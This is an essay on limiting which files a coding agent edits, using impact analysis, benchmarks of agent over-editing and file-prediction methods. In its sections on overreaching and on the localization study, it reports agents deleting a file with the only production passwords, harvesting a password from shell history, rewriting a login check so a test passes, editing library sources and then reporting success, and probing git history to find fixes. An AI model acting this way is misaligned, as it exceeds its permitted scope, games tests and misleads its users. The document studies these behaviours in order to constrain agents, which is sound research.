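# Using change impact analysis and program slicing to limit what a coding agent edits

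## What an edit footprint is, and how it differs from a change's impact

Change impact analysis is a set of techniques for estimating which parts of a program a change involves. One of them, program slicing, finds the statements that can affect a given point in a program, or the statements that the point can affect. Programmers have used both for decades to plan maintenance and decide which tests to rerun. They could also help limit what a coding agent edits. An agent working in a large codebase can write to far more files than its task requires, so a tool could estimate which files the task involves and flag any edit outside them. Whether this works depends on separating the parts of a program that a change affects from the parts that somebody has to edit, a distinction that the older literature often blurs.

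### What an agent does in a repository

A repository is the directory that holds a project's source code, tests, documentation and history of changes. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a given goal. A program called the harness runs the loop. It sends the model the task description, runs any tool calls in the reply (asking the user first, if configured to), adds the results to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model signals that it has finished. Given an ordinary bug report, the agent searches for the relevant code, opens files, edits them, runs the tests and edits again. Robbes and colleagues looked for traces of such agents in 128,018 GitHub projects and estimated that 22 to 29 percent had adopted them by February 2026.

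The harness that Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* gives the model eight tools for exploring and changing a project. Five of them only read, list, search or fetch. The other three write a whole file, replace a string inside a file, and run a shell command. The shell makes it harder to know what an agent changed, because one command can rewrite a hundred files without calling the editing tools. Shell use is not rare either, as Fan and colleagues found that models skilled with the shell work effectively with no other tools.

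The reliable record of a run is therefore a comparison of the repository before and after it. A run's footprint is the set of files (or, at a finer grain, functions) that it creates, changes or deletes. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents overstepping their tasks, makes this comparison and separately counts the runs that created, updated or deleted files without a request. It ignores temporary files that the agent removes before finishing and filters out the caches that appear whenever code runs. The researchers inspect altered text files by hand, since running code can also change them. A limit on edits needs similar filtering, or it will flag runs for creating cache files.

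### An example with eight files

Take the repository of a small shop. When one file imports another, it uses code from it.

| File | What it holds | What it imports |
|---|---|---|
| money.py | rounding and formatting of amounts | nothing |
| cart.py | cart totals | money |
| invoice.py | invoices | money |
| report.py | sales reports | invoice |
| api.py | the web interface | cart, invoice, auth |
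| auth.py | logins | nothing |
| tests/test_invoice.py | tests of the invoices | invoice |
| docs/prices.md | an explanation of prices for customers | nothing |

The task is "prices should round half up". Suppose money.py rounds ties to the nearest even digit, as Python's built-in function does, so 0.125 becomes 0.12 instead of the 0.13 the shop wants. One function in money.py has to change. The test contains an expected total calculated under the old rule, and the document explains that rule to customers, so both have to change too. These three files are the needed set, which is the set of files a correct solution has to change. The permitted set is the files a run can change without the limit flagging them. If a run edits the three needed files and also tidies up auth.py, its footprint is four files, and a working limit will flag auth.py.

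In a real project, the needed set isn't given. The usual substitute is the reference patch, the change that the project's developers merged for the task. This patch can contain unneeded edits, because developers include unrelated work in their patches. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (Stengg, Macho and Pinzger, 2026) reports on 1,931 hand-labelled pieces of changed code from 263 merged commits (a commit is one recorded set of changes) in 22 Java projects. Some of the changes had no relation to the bug in question, even though earlier researchers had already separated out the tangled ones. The patch is also only one of several possible solutions, so it can omit edits that a different solution would make. For example, an agent could leave money.py alone and put the new rule into cart.py and invoice.py. This would be poor design, but it might well still fix every price. A comparison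 with the reference patch would nevertheless count two unneeded edits and one missing edit.

A stricter definition of need counts part of a patch as needed only if the task's tests fail without it. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) applies this definition by splitting a patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines, undoing one block at a time and rerunning the tests. On the developers' own patches in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of Python tasks, the tests alone marked 33 percent of the code blocks as unneeded. A stronger check, which also compares the program's behaviour with and without the block, reduced that to 3 percent. But this check uses the developer's patch as its standard, so on developers' code it tests little more than whether a block has any observable effect, and the 3 percent is weak evidence that the check measures need well.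 The 33 percent is more informative because it shows that tests miss a good deal of what developers had reason to write. Tests miss documentation entirely, so every test in the shop still passes if the edit to docs/prices.md is undone. The reference patch remains the better approximation for a limit on files, though a run can depart from it and still be right.

### Affected parts and parts to edit

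Impact analysis is much older than coding agents. *Impact Analysis*, a textbook chapter by Jönsson and Lindvall, traces it to a 1972 paper by Haney, who assigned each pair of modules a probability that a change in one would force a change in the other. By the early 1990s the term had so many meanings that Arnold and Bohner tried to standardise the vocabulary in *Impact Analysis* (1993). In their terms, an analysis begins with a starting impact set, the objects that someone thinks the change will touch first, and expands it into an estimated impact set. Comparing the estimate with the actual impact set after the work shows how good it was. In 1996 they collected the scattered research in a book, *Software Change Impact Analysis*. Soon afterwards, the year 2000 problem led many organisations to search for all their code that handled dates.

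Arnold and Bohner's definition covers two activities, finding what to modify in order to make a change and finding what the change may affect, and researchers have continued to use "impact" for both. For Arnold and Bohner, the actual impact set contains the objects that somebody modified. Jönsson and Lindvall, who adopt their sets, describe it as the objects that the change affected. Falessi, Roll and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Historical Associations between Requirements and Source Code to Identify Impacted Classes*, mean the classes that developers should modify for a new requirement. Musco, Carette and colleagues (2015), in *A Learning Algorithm for Change Impact Prediction*, mean the tests that fail after a change. They report that following every chain of function calls catches 85 percent of the impact, but this figure counts failing tests, and nobody in the experiment had to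 edit anything in response, so it is weak support for using call chains to limit edits. From here on, "impact set" means the parts of a program whose behaviour a change may affect, whether or not they need editing.

A limit on what an agent edits needs the edit footprint, the set of places that must be edited. A function may have a hundred callers that all return different results once it changes, yet none of them needs an edit. In the shop, cart.py and invoice.py will produce different totals after the fix, as intended, but neither file has to be edited. Code analysis can also miss places that do need an edit. The document needs one, but it imports nothing and nothing imports it, so no analysis of the code will find it. Jönsson and Lindvall make the same point about user manuals, which have to change with the program but which work on source code tends to leave out.

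Sometimes an affected part does need an edit, and this is the hard case. Stengg and colleagues give the example of a method that sorts its results. If the sorting criterion changes, the callers that relied on the old order need an update, while the rest do not. A dependence graph, which records which pieces of code use which others, contains all of the calls but not which callers rely on the order, so the graph alone isn't enough to identify the callers that need an edit.

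Maintenance programmers could tolerate overestimates of a change's impact because a person reviewed the estimate before editing anything. Arnold and Bohner call an impact a part "worthy of inspection". *A survey of code-based change impact analysis techniques* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2012) describes a workflow in which a tool marks the neighbours of a changed class, the programmer inspects each one, and the spread stops at any class that needs no edit. Testers use the estimate in a similar way. In a case from *Managing Object-Oriented Integration and Regression Testing*, a coarse analysis of one changed method listed five classes for retesting, and a finer analysis reduced the list to that method and one other. In both settings, an overestimate wastes somebody's time. When the estimate automatically limits what a coding agent may edit, nobody reviews it first, so an overestimate allows the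 agent to edit code that the change doesn't require.

A change's edit footprint and its impact nearly coincide in at least one setting. *From Ripple to Boundary* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment platform where engineers draw design diagrams and an agent writes the code from them. The system computes which diagrams a design change affects, looks up the code files that belong to those diagrams, and instructs the agent to edit only those files. Because the code is derived from the diagrams, the files belonging to an affected diagram are the ones to edit. The paper reports that more than ten real diagrams were updated with no unintended modifications, though the evaluation so far is qualitative. Most repositories have no such diagrams to derive code from, and they still lack a way to determine which affected files should be edited.

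### Precision, recall and the errors of a limit

Two ratios measure how well an estimate matches the truth. Write $P$ for the permitted set and $N$ for the needed set:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|P \cap N|}{|P|} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|P \cap N|}{|N|}$$

Precision is the share of the permitted files that the task needs, and recall is the share of the needed files that the limit permits. Li and colleagues give the same formulas, with the estimated impact set in place of $P$ and the actual impact set in place of $N$. Here are four possible limits for the rounding task.

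| Permitted set | Precision | Recall | Effect on a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| money.py | 1/1 | 1/3 | flags the needed edits to the test and the document |
| money.py, invoice.py, tests/test_invoice.py | 2/3 | 2/3 | flags the needed edit to the document; lets a needless rewrite of invoice.py pass |
| money.py, tests/test_invoice.py, docs/prices.md | 3/3 | 3/3 | flags any edit to the other five files |
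| all eight files | 3/8 | 3/3 | flags no edit to an existing file |

Low recall produces false alarms, where the limit flags a run for an edit that the task needed. Low precision produces missed excess, where an unneeded edit goes unflagged because it falls inside the permitted set. An analysis of existing code cannot list files that do not exist yet, so a limit made of existing files will flag every new file, needed or not, unless it has a separate rule for new files.

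Jönsson and Lindvall recount a study at the telecom company Ericsson in which developers predicted which of a system's 136 C++ classes would change to meet a set of new requirements. They named 30, and all 30 did change, so precision was perfect. But 94 classes changed in total, so recall was only about 32 percent. Used as a limit on edits, the prediction would have flagged work on the other 64 classes, presumably most of it necessary. The developers were estimating a whole batch of requirements at an early stage, so the figures do not carry over to an agent with one bug to fix. But the study does show that an estimate can include only classes that change and still miss too many to be useful as a limit.

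Average recall also makes a limit look better than it is, because a single missing file is enough to cause a false alarm. If a limit includes each needed file with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others, a task with three needed files avoids a false alarm 73 percent of the time, and a task with ten only 35 percent. Inclusiveness, which Jönsson and Lindvall credit to Fasolino and Visaggio, is a better measure. It equals 1 if the estimate contains everything in the actual set and 0 otherwise. Its average over many tasks is the share of tasks on which a run that changes exactly the needed files would cause no false alarm.

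Precision misleads in the opposite direction, at least in big repositories, by making a useful limit look bad. A limit with 10 percent precision on a three-file task permits thirty files, but it still rules out more than 99 percent of a five-thousand-file repository, very likely including auth.py. Arnold and Bohner used a separate ratio for this, the size of the estimate over the size of the system, and a limit should be judged on both that ratio and precision.

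A prediction with perfect precision can still let excess edits through. If the agent fixes the rounding in money.py and rewrites the currency formatting in the same file, a limit on files allows both edits. A limit on functions would catch the second, but it requires a finer prediction, which is hard to get right. Stengg and colleagues gave their tool the true seed edits, the ones that directly address the bug, and had it predict which other methods, fields and classes had to change as a consequence. Their best version reached an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of 29 percent when names had to match in full and 33 percent under looser matching, which was 8 points above the best earlier tool.

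## How often coding agents change more than the task needs

A limit on files is worth building only if agents often write to files that their tasks do not need. Agents do exceed their tasks, but a list of files cannot catch a good part of the excess. In the shop example, a limit would flag a stray edit to auth.py but not a needless rewrite of money.py, which the agent is allowed to edit. It also would not flag a package upgrade or the deletion of last year's sales from the database, since neither is an edit to the repository's files. Researchers have measured all of these problems, mostly on separate benchmarks and with older models.

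### Unrelated files

The most direct figures come from SWE-MISBEHAVIOR, the benchmark that compares the repository before and after each run. Do and colleagues built its 7,427 tasks from 115 real Python repositories and scored each run on 11 metrics. The tasks are small and precisely worded. In code generation tasks, the agent writes the body of one named function. In file management tasks, it deletes a file, or moves a function to another file and repairs the imports. In system interaction tasks, it runs or tests a function and reports the result, so it has no reason to change existing files.

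Two of the metrics closely match what a file limit would flag. File Update covers unrequested changes to existing files, and File Create covers unrequested new files. Both are yes-or-no scores, which suits a limit that flags whole runs, but a run with one such file counts the same as a run with twenty.

Do and colleagues tested four models from 2025. They ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B in each of three open-source agents (OpenHands, smolagents and Agno), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code. Each pairing of agent and model attempted 1,000 of the tasks, with 600 in code generation and 200 in each of the other families. The table gives the share of runs that modified an unrelated file, as a range where an agent ran with several models.

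| Agent | Code generation | File management | System interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.0% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| OpenHands | 0.2–3.2% | 2.0–21.5% | 0–30.0% |
| smolagents | 0% | 1.0–5.0% | 0–11.0% |
| Agno | 0–0.2% | 0–13.5% | 0–2.0% |

When the task names one function in one file, agents rarely touch another file, so a limit would prevent few edits. The 21.5 percent comes from Qwen3-Coder in OpenHands, and nearly all of it from tasks that move a function. None of its simple deletions touched an unrelated file, but 52 percent of its runs did when moving a function into a new file, and 30 percent did when moving one into an existing file. Each of these rates is based on only 50 runs. Moving a function also requires changes to some other files, because every file that imports the function needs a new import. A limit would have to allow those edits and block the rest, and it is hard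 to predict which files need to change.

Edits are easier to limit in system interaction tasks because these require no changes to existing files, so the harness can forbid all such changes. In one run, smolagents with Gemini 2.5 Flash had to test a function in boto, a library for Amazon's cloud services. It got past compatibility problems by altering two of the library's own source files, edits that even a crude limit would have flagged. It then ran its test, deleted the test script and reported success.

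In system-interaction tasks, unrequested new files are more common than unrequested changes to existing ones. Claude Code left an unrequested file in 79 percent of its runs on these tasks, and OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder did so in 78 percent. In code generation, no pairing of agent and model exceeded 10 percent. Most of the files were test scripts and drafts. They do little harm, but they are so common that most flags on system-interaction tasks will depend on how the edit limit treats new files.

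Agents also delete the wrong files. In one file-management task, the agent has to find and remove the file that does not belong in a package. Do and colleagues recorded an unrequested deletion in 92 percent of smolagents runs with GPT-5. The agent is misreading the task more than overreaching, but a limit that covers deletions would catch the error if whoever set the limit had identified the right file.

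Both the model and the harness affect these rates. GPT-5 modified unrelated files in 1 percent of file-management runs inside smolagents, 2 percent inside OpenHands and 13.5 percent inside Agno. Do and colleagues trace many of the stray edits in OpenHands to its file tool, which combines reading and writing, so the agent can write even during tasks that only require reading. A rate measured in one harness does not reliably predict the rate in another, even with the same model.

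### Actions outside the code

Agents sometimes make unnecessary changes to their environment rather than to the source files. The Environment Integrity metric in SWE-MISBEHAVIOR covers unneeded package installations, changes to system settings and git operations that alter the state of the repository. The highest rate was 53 percent, for OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash on system interaction tasks. Claude Code's rate on the same tasks was 28 percent.

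These numbers are less reliable than the file counts because a language model produced them by reading the logs. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 92.5 percent of 200 runs, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would give, was −0.01. Do and colleagues say violations were rare in much of the sample, so a few disagreements could push kappa to zero. That may be right, but it also means the check gives no evidence that the model can detect violations.

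For *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 scenarios, each with a harmless request and at least one trap, which is an out-of-scope action the agent might take. A fixed rule can detect these actions from the run's records, so the study didn't use a model as judge. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a directory that contains rubbish, project files and an old settings file with the only copy of the production passwords. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted everything.

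Across about 7,500 runs with six models, the share of runs that fell into at least one trap varied widely by product:

| Product | Runs with an out-of-scope action |
|---|---|
| OpenHands | 0.2–4.5% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4–13.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.0–16.9% |
| Claude Code | 11.8–27.7% |

The highest rate, 27.7 percent, was for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, but the same model overstepped in only 1.1 percent of runs in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenHands stopping to ask before it continues. That explanation is uncertain because they ran the products with confirmation prompts switched off. A user who leaves the prompts on could refuse some of these actions.

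These percentages don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because every scenario contains a limit the agent could overstep. The rules also flag too many runs. Two people re-examined 50 runs and upheld 19 of the 25 that the rules had flagged, but they found no violations that the rules had missed.

A file limit would catch only part of this behaviour. It would catch the deletion of the password file if it covered deletions. In another scenario, the user asked Claude Code, running GLM-4.6, to deploy a service, and it searched the shell history for a database password and wrote the password into a deployment file. The limit could flag the write but not the search. In a third, the user wanted a failing test to pass, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the login check to let everybody through. The file containing that check could easily be in the permitted set for the task,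 in which case the limit would flag nothing.

### Stating the scope in the prompt

There would be little need to enforce boundaries if agents always stayed within those stated in the prompt. Qu and colleagues tested this on a separate set of 76 scenarios, each in two versions that were identical except that only one stated what the user had consented to. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 never overstepped when the prompt included this statement, but overstepped in 13 of the 76 scenarios (17.1 percent) without it. With Sonnet 4.6, removing the statement raised the rate from 3.9 to 15.8 percent.

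The effect almost disappeared in the full set of 500 scenarios, where the researchers varied four other features along with how explicit the boundary was, including prompt style and the number of distracting files. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4 percent of the scenarios with no stated boundary and 11.8 percent of those with an explicit one, a difference that chance could easily produce. Qu and colleagues treat the 76 scenarios as a hand-picked, sensitive group that shows the largest effect to expect. Results on this smaller set also varied widely with the random seed. On the version without the passage, Claude Code with MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 21.1 percent of the scenarios under one seed and 6.6 percent under another.

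Do and colleagues got a similarly modest result by adding a dozen written rules to the prompt, including one against modifying unrelated files. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of runs that modified such files fell from 15.2 to 10.7 percent in OpenHands and from 5.3 to 4.8 percent in smolagents. Telling an agent its limit is easy and probably helps a little, but the harness still has to check what the agent writes.

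Telling the agent its limit also carries a risk. The boundaries in these experiments were correct because the researchers had designed the tasks, but a tool's estimate of which files the agent may edit will sometimes omit one it needs. An agent that doesn't know the limit will edit that file and cause a false alarm, which a person can dismiss. If the agent knows the limit and obeys it, the fix will be incomplete, with no flag to show why.

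A test of how much coding agents need an edit limit should leave the limit out of the prompt. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent given a written limit follows the text instead of inferring the limit itself. A test that states the limit would therefore understate how often agents exceed it when they haven't been told what it is.

### Too much rewritten in the right file

SWE-MISBEHAVIOR contains signs of unnecessary edits that a file limit would not catch. In its code-generation tasks, the agent is given a function's signature and description and needs to write only the body. OpenHands with GPT-5 changed the existing description in 59 percent of runs but modified an unrelated file in only 0.5 percent.

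Measuring this kind of excess requires knowing how small the right edit would have been. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, arranged to know it by creating the bugs themselves. They took 400 short Python functions with working tests, made one or two small errors in each, such as turning < into <=, and asked models for a repair. Undoing the errors is a known minimal fix, and it never touches more than two lines. They then measured the excess of each repair that passed the tests:

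$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

Here $C$ is the broken function, $G$ the original and $M$ the model's version. The distance $d$ is the number of tokens (names, operators and other small units of code) that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. An excess of 0.3 means, roughly, that the model changed a further 30 percent of the function beyond what the fix required.

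OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an excess of 0.30, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had 0.07, and the average over 50 combinations of model and setting was 0.195. In one case the fix was a single line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks and conversions that no test required. In a larger collection of 8,195 passing repairs by five models, Zhu and colleagues found that 68 percent were bigger than the known fix.

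A manual check of 100 repairs with high measured excess found unneeded edits in 79, valid alternative fixes in 17, and no clear answer in the other four. So the measure mostly detects unneeded edits, at least when the measured excess is high.

Of the 530 repairs with the highest excess, 35 percent also altered the function's outputs or side effects. One wrote a single block of data where the original had written one record per line. The tests still passed, but other code that read the records might fail. Limiting which files or functions the agent may edit would not prevent this, because the whole rewrite takes place inside the function that had to change. Catching it requires a limit on the size of the edit or a check on its effects.

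Models respond better to a request for small edits than agents did to a stated boundary. When Zhu and colleagues added a clause asking the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible", the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the pass rate rose by about two points. They also tried a three-line limit on one small model, and its excess fell from 0.123 to 0.024 with no loss of correct repairs. These were single requests about short functions, though, with no repository to explore or commands to run.

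*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), by Wangrong Zhu, Miaosen Chai and colleagues, gives the result as a precision, the share of edited lines that the repair needed. It allows up to two extra lines per bug, as long as the repair depends on them. On 5,751 programs with one to four single-line bugs, and with instructions to edit as little as possible, the models scored as follows:

| Model | Precision of the edits | Programs passing all tests |
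|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 45.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 39.7% | 76.1% |

The pass rates are nearly equal, so a developer looking only at test results would not notice that more than half of the lines GPT-5.1-Codex edited did not need to change. The absolute figures make the models look somewhat worse than they are, because the researchers had removed 1,838 programs that most of the models repaired perfectly. Newer models did better on a second set with longer bugs, some in real repositories. On the second set, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 78 percent precision and GPT-5.5 reached 61 percent.

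On a sample of 500 programs, letting models retry with test results and error messages, as an agent can, raised their pass rates but left the precision of their edits unchanged or lower. Claude Code, with the tests available, reached about 50 percent precision. The researchers attribute this to models treating a failed test as a reason to rewrite more of the program instead of using it to locate the fault.

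### Agents' pull requests

All of these figures come from benchmarks, but other studies examine pull requests, the proposed changes that a real project's maintainers review and merge. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests from five coding agents with 5,081 from people. The human pull requests touched more files, with a Cliff's delta of 0.45, which by convention is a medium effect. (Cliff's delta here is the chance that a random human pull request touches more files than a random agent one, minus the chance of the reverse.) People also deleted more code, but the amounts added were closer. GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Devin made consistently small changes, while Claude Code and OpenAI Codex varied more.

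This is some evidence against the idea that agents' changes usually spread across a project, but it cannot show that agents needed to change all the files they did. An agent that changes two files when one would do still changes fewer than a person who needs to change six. Ogenrwot and Businge did not match the pull requests by task, and developers may well give agents the smaller tasks. They also counted only merged pull requests, which leaves out any that a maintainer rejected for changing too much. Their data date from November 2025, before many of the agents now in use.

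The following table sets the measured rates of each kind of excess beside what a limit on files could catch.

| Kind of excess | Measured rate | Visible to a file-level limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing file modified without a request | Do and colleagues: 0–3% of runs in code generation, 0–22% in file management, 0–30% in system interaction | Yes, unless the file is in the permitted set |
| New file left behind | Do and colleagues: 0–10% in code generation, 3–79% in system interaction | Yes, but telling needed from unneeded takes a separate rule |
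| Needless rewriting inside the right file | Zhu and colleagues: 68% of passing repairs larger than the known fix; *Precise Debugging Benchmark*: 28–60% of edited lines unneeded | No |
| Unneeded change to the environment | Do and colleagues: 0–10% in code generation, up to 53% in system interaction, by an uncertain judge | No, except where it changes a file in the repository |
| Out-of-scope action in a scenario with a trap | Qu and colleagues: 0.2–28% of runs | Only if it writes or deletes a file outside the permitted set |

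## Predicting the files to edit from the task description

Before an agent makes its first edit, the only guide to a task's scope is the task description, usually an issue (a bug report or feature request filed with the project). A predictor uses this text to list the files likely to need changes. The whole list can become the permitted set, or the most likely file can become a seed, the starting point for other analyses. A predictor can be accurate enough to supply seeds but too weak to set a limit by itself, because a seed only has to be one file that needs a change, while a permitted set has to contain every such file.

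### Four ways to find the files

*Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (Fattha, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compares text matching, fixed pipelines, graph search and free exploration on the same issues.

Text matching treats the issue as a search query. The usual method, which Dihan, Awal and Ahsan (2026), in *PatchRecall*, describe as a standard first step in automated repair, is a formula called BM25 that scores each file by the words it shares with the issue. For an issue $q$ and a file $f$, the score is

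$$\text{score}(f,q) = \sum_{w \in q} \text{idf}(w)\,\frac{n(w,f)\,(k_1+1)}{n(w,f)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|f|/\bar{\ell}\right)}$$

Here $n(w,f)$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs in the file $f$, $|f|$ is the file's length and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average file length. The weight $\text{idf}(w)$ is larger for words that few files contain. With the common settings $k_1 = 1.2$ and $b = 0.75$, a word that occurs once in a file of average length adds $\text{idf}(w)$ to the file's score, and a word that occurs ten times adds only 1.96 times as much. The same count adds less to the score of a longer file.

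BM25 needs no language model and takes almost no compute, but it finds files that share words with the issue, and these may not be the files to change. For the shop's task, "prices should round half up", it would probably rank docs/prices.md and money.py highly. It could miss the test, which might contain only an expected total and none of those words. *Skip the Compressor* (Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from DVC, a tool for versioning data. The issue was a shell script that ran two DVC commands, and the fix belonged in repo/diff.py, but BM25 returned code from seven test files instead. For 29 percent of 298 recent issues, the whole files that BM25 ranked highest, up to a limit of about 13,000 tokens of code, included none of the files to edit.

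A fixed pipeline uses a language model in a set sequence of steps. In the first step of Agentless, the model receives the issue and an outline of the repository's structure and lists up to five files to edit. Later steps narrow these down to functions and lines. The first step takes little compute because the model processes very little code.

LocAgent turns the repository into a graph of its directories, files, classes and functions, and a model searches this graph with special tools. LocAgent runs the search twice and merges the two rankings.

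The last option is to have an agent explore the repository in the same loop as a coding agent but return a list of files instead of a patch. Fattha and colleagues give it about 49 turns to call tools. The harness should make the repository read-only during this step. Fattha and colleagues forbade edits only in the prompt, and in one run the agent still wrote its answer to a new file.

### A comparison on 105 issues

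Fattha and colleagues at Singapore Management University took 105 issues from three Python projects: 57 from Ansible (a tool for automating servers), 22 from Open Library (a web catalogue of books) and 26 from qutebrowser (a web browser). For each issue, the true file set was the files changed in the pull request that resolved it, including documentation but not tests, changelogs, or build and tooling files. These exclusions reduced 727 changed files to 324. In the shop example, money.py and docs/prices.md would count and the test would not. They also dropped predicted files of the excluded kinds before scoring, so listing tests did not lower a method's score.

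The agents could have cheated by looking up the fix in the project's later history. To prevent this, the researchers gave each agent a copy of the repository with a single commit, and blocked network access and git commands in the code that most of the agents ran. Agents tried 69 git commands, some of which searched the history for words from the issue. Anyone who tests a predictor on old issues needs a similar precaution.

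The table gives each method's pooled F1, computed from the correct, extra and missing files across all issues. It also gives the number of issues for which the method predicted every file in the true set, averaged over three or more runs. All methods except Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used the same small model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Method | Tokens per issue | Pooled F1 | Whole set found (of 105) | Whole set found, issues with two or more files (of 83) |
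|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no repository access | 1,000 | 0.199 | 13.3 | 5.5 |
| Agentless, file step | 4,000 | 0.395 | 28.0 | 12.0 |
| LocAgent | 1,370,000 | 0.540 | 49.7 | 29.0 |
| Exploring agent, Python session only | 650,000 | 0.677 | 46.0 | 24.7 |
| Exploring agent with search and viewing tools | 850,000 | 0.695 | 51.3 | 31.7 |
| Codex with GPT-6.1-Terra | 110,000 | 0.751 | 50.0 | 29.0 |

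BM25 scored between 0.31 and 0.50, depending on the project and period.

Most of the improvement comes from letting the model look at the repository. Without access, Haiku often guessed at the project's layout, and 36 percent of the paths it named were source files that did not exist. That share fell to 1 percent when it could explore. More elaborate designs added little. Special search and viewing tools raised F1 by 0.019, a difference that chance could explain. The gain was small because the model wrote its own searches in Python when it lacked these tools. Adding a set of specialist agents, each covering one part of the repository, lowered F1 to 0.664. A plain agent loop is therefore a reasonable first predictor, and using a stronger model is a better way to improve it than adding structure. The token counts exaggerate the cost of exploring, since most of the tokens are earlier conversation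 that the provider stores and charges less for.

One weakness of the study is that Codex could see the fix when it wrote the text of 38 of the Ansible issues. On the other 67, the exploring agent scored 0.689 and Codex 0.736, so the Codex-written texts probably did not inflate the results much.

The whole-set counts matter more than F1 for limiting edits because they measure inclusiveness. Codex found the whole set for 50 of the 105 issues. If an agent were permitted to edit only the files Codex listed, it would be flagged on the other 55 even if it changed exactly the same source files as the developers. Codex found the whole set for 21 of the 22 issues with one source file, but for only 29 of the 83 with two or more.

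F1 can rank predictors in the wrong order for limiting edits. LocAgent's F1 is far below Codex's, yet it found the whole set of files about as often. It returns longer lists, and on Python files its recall was 81 percent at a precision of 45 percent. F1 penalises the extra files heavily, but a limit on a large repository is usually still useful with a few of them included. LocAgent achieved this even though it can predict only Python files, so a separate rule for documentation and configuration might well improve it.

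### Files that every method misses

The pull requests in this study created 10 new source files and 175 other new files, mostly tests and changelog entries. No method predicted the exact path of more than 30 percent of the new source files or 2 percent of the others. Agentless and LocAgent choose only from existing files, so they found none. The exploring agents proposed new tests and changelog entries, but their file names rarely matched the developers'. The separate rule for new files should specify where an agent may create them, such as "new tests are allowed in the tests directory", because a list of exact names will nearly always be wrong.

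Documentation is harder to predict when people write it by hand. In qutebrowser, Codex found 91 percent of the documentation files that changed, but nearly all of these were the same page, a list of settings that a program generates from one configuration file. In the 2020 Ansible issues, the documentation was prose spread over 15 guides and shared snippets, and the issues did not mention it. Codex found only 23 percent of those documentation files, compared with 73 percent of the code files. The shop's docs/prices.md is also prose, but its task contains the word "prices", which may make the file easier to predict.

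The whole-set counts also leave out existing tests, which an agent often has to change in a real task. A limit could permit edits to every test file, but then it would not catch an agent that weakens a test to make it pass.

### Tasks with one file and tasks with many

A predictor's score depends heavily on how many files its test tasks change. Fattha and colleagues found that 14 percent of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified change more than one file, compared with 86 percent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark. If Codex kept the success rates above (21 of 22 on single-file issues and 29 of 83 on the rest), it would find every file to edit on about 87 percent of the tasks in Verified but only 44 percent in Pro. This estimate is rough because the benchmarks differ in other ways, but it shows that a limit that works on Verified could fail on more than half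 of the tasks in a project where most changes span several files.

Another reason SWE-bench Verified may be easy is that models may have seen its projects and fixes in training. Yang and colleagues point to evidence that models can often name the files to edit in its tasks from the issue text alone. A predictor does not have this advantage on a company's private code.

Mobile apps are an extreme case because a screen's code, layout, translated text and build settings may all have to change together. In *MobileDev-Bench*, Fakorede, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) collected 407 tasks from 19 apps, whose fixes change a mean of 12.9 files and a median of 5. They ran an adapted version of Agentless with four models from 2025 and compared the files its patches changed with those the developers changed. The last column of the table gives the highest recall possible for a patch that changes only one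 file.

| Files in the developers' fix | Recall, range over four models | Highest recall for a one-file patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35–55% | 100% |
| 2–3 | 20–24% | 33–50% |
| 4–5 | 10–13% | 20–25% |
| 6–10 | 7–9% | 10–17% |
| 11 or more | 2–3% | 9% or less |

The patches changed only 1.0 to 1.1 files on average, so recall had to fall roughly as the last column does. Precision stayed between about 35 and 66 percent, so the models were about as likely to pick a correct file in a big task as in a small one, but they usually stopped after one. These results reflect a pipeline that writes small patches more than how well a model could list the files if asked. They still show that the files changed in one quick attempted fix are too few to serve as the permitted set for a large task.

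### Asking a stronger model several times

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that when one answer misses files, asking again and permitting every file that any answer names helps only a little. They gave GPT-5.6 each of 300 recent issues from different repositories and a list of the file paths that shared the most words with the issue, then asked which files had to change. The model did not explore the code. The developers had changed an average of 1.86 existing files per issue.

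| Files kept | Files per issue | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named in all of five answers | 1.59 | 0.716 | 0.604 |
| Named in both of two answers | 1.71 | 0.705 | 0.631 |
| Named in either of two answers | 2.23 | 0.655 | 0.674 |
| Named in any of five answers | 2.53 | 0.627 | 0.689 |

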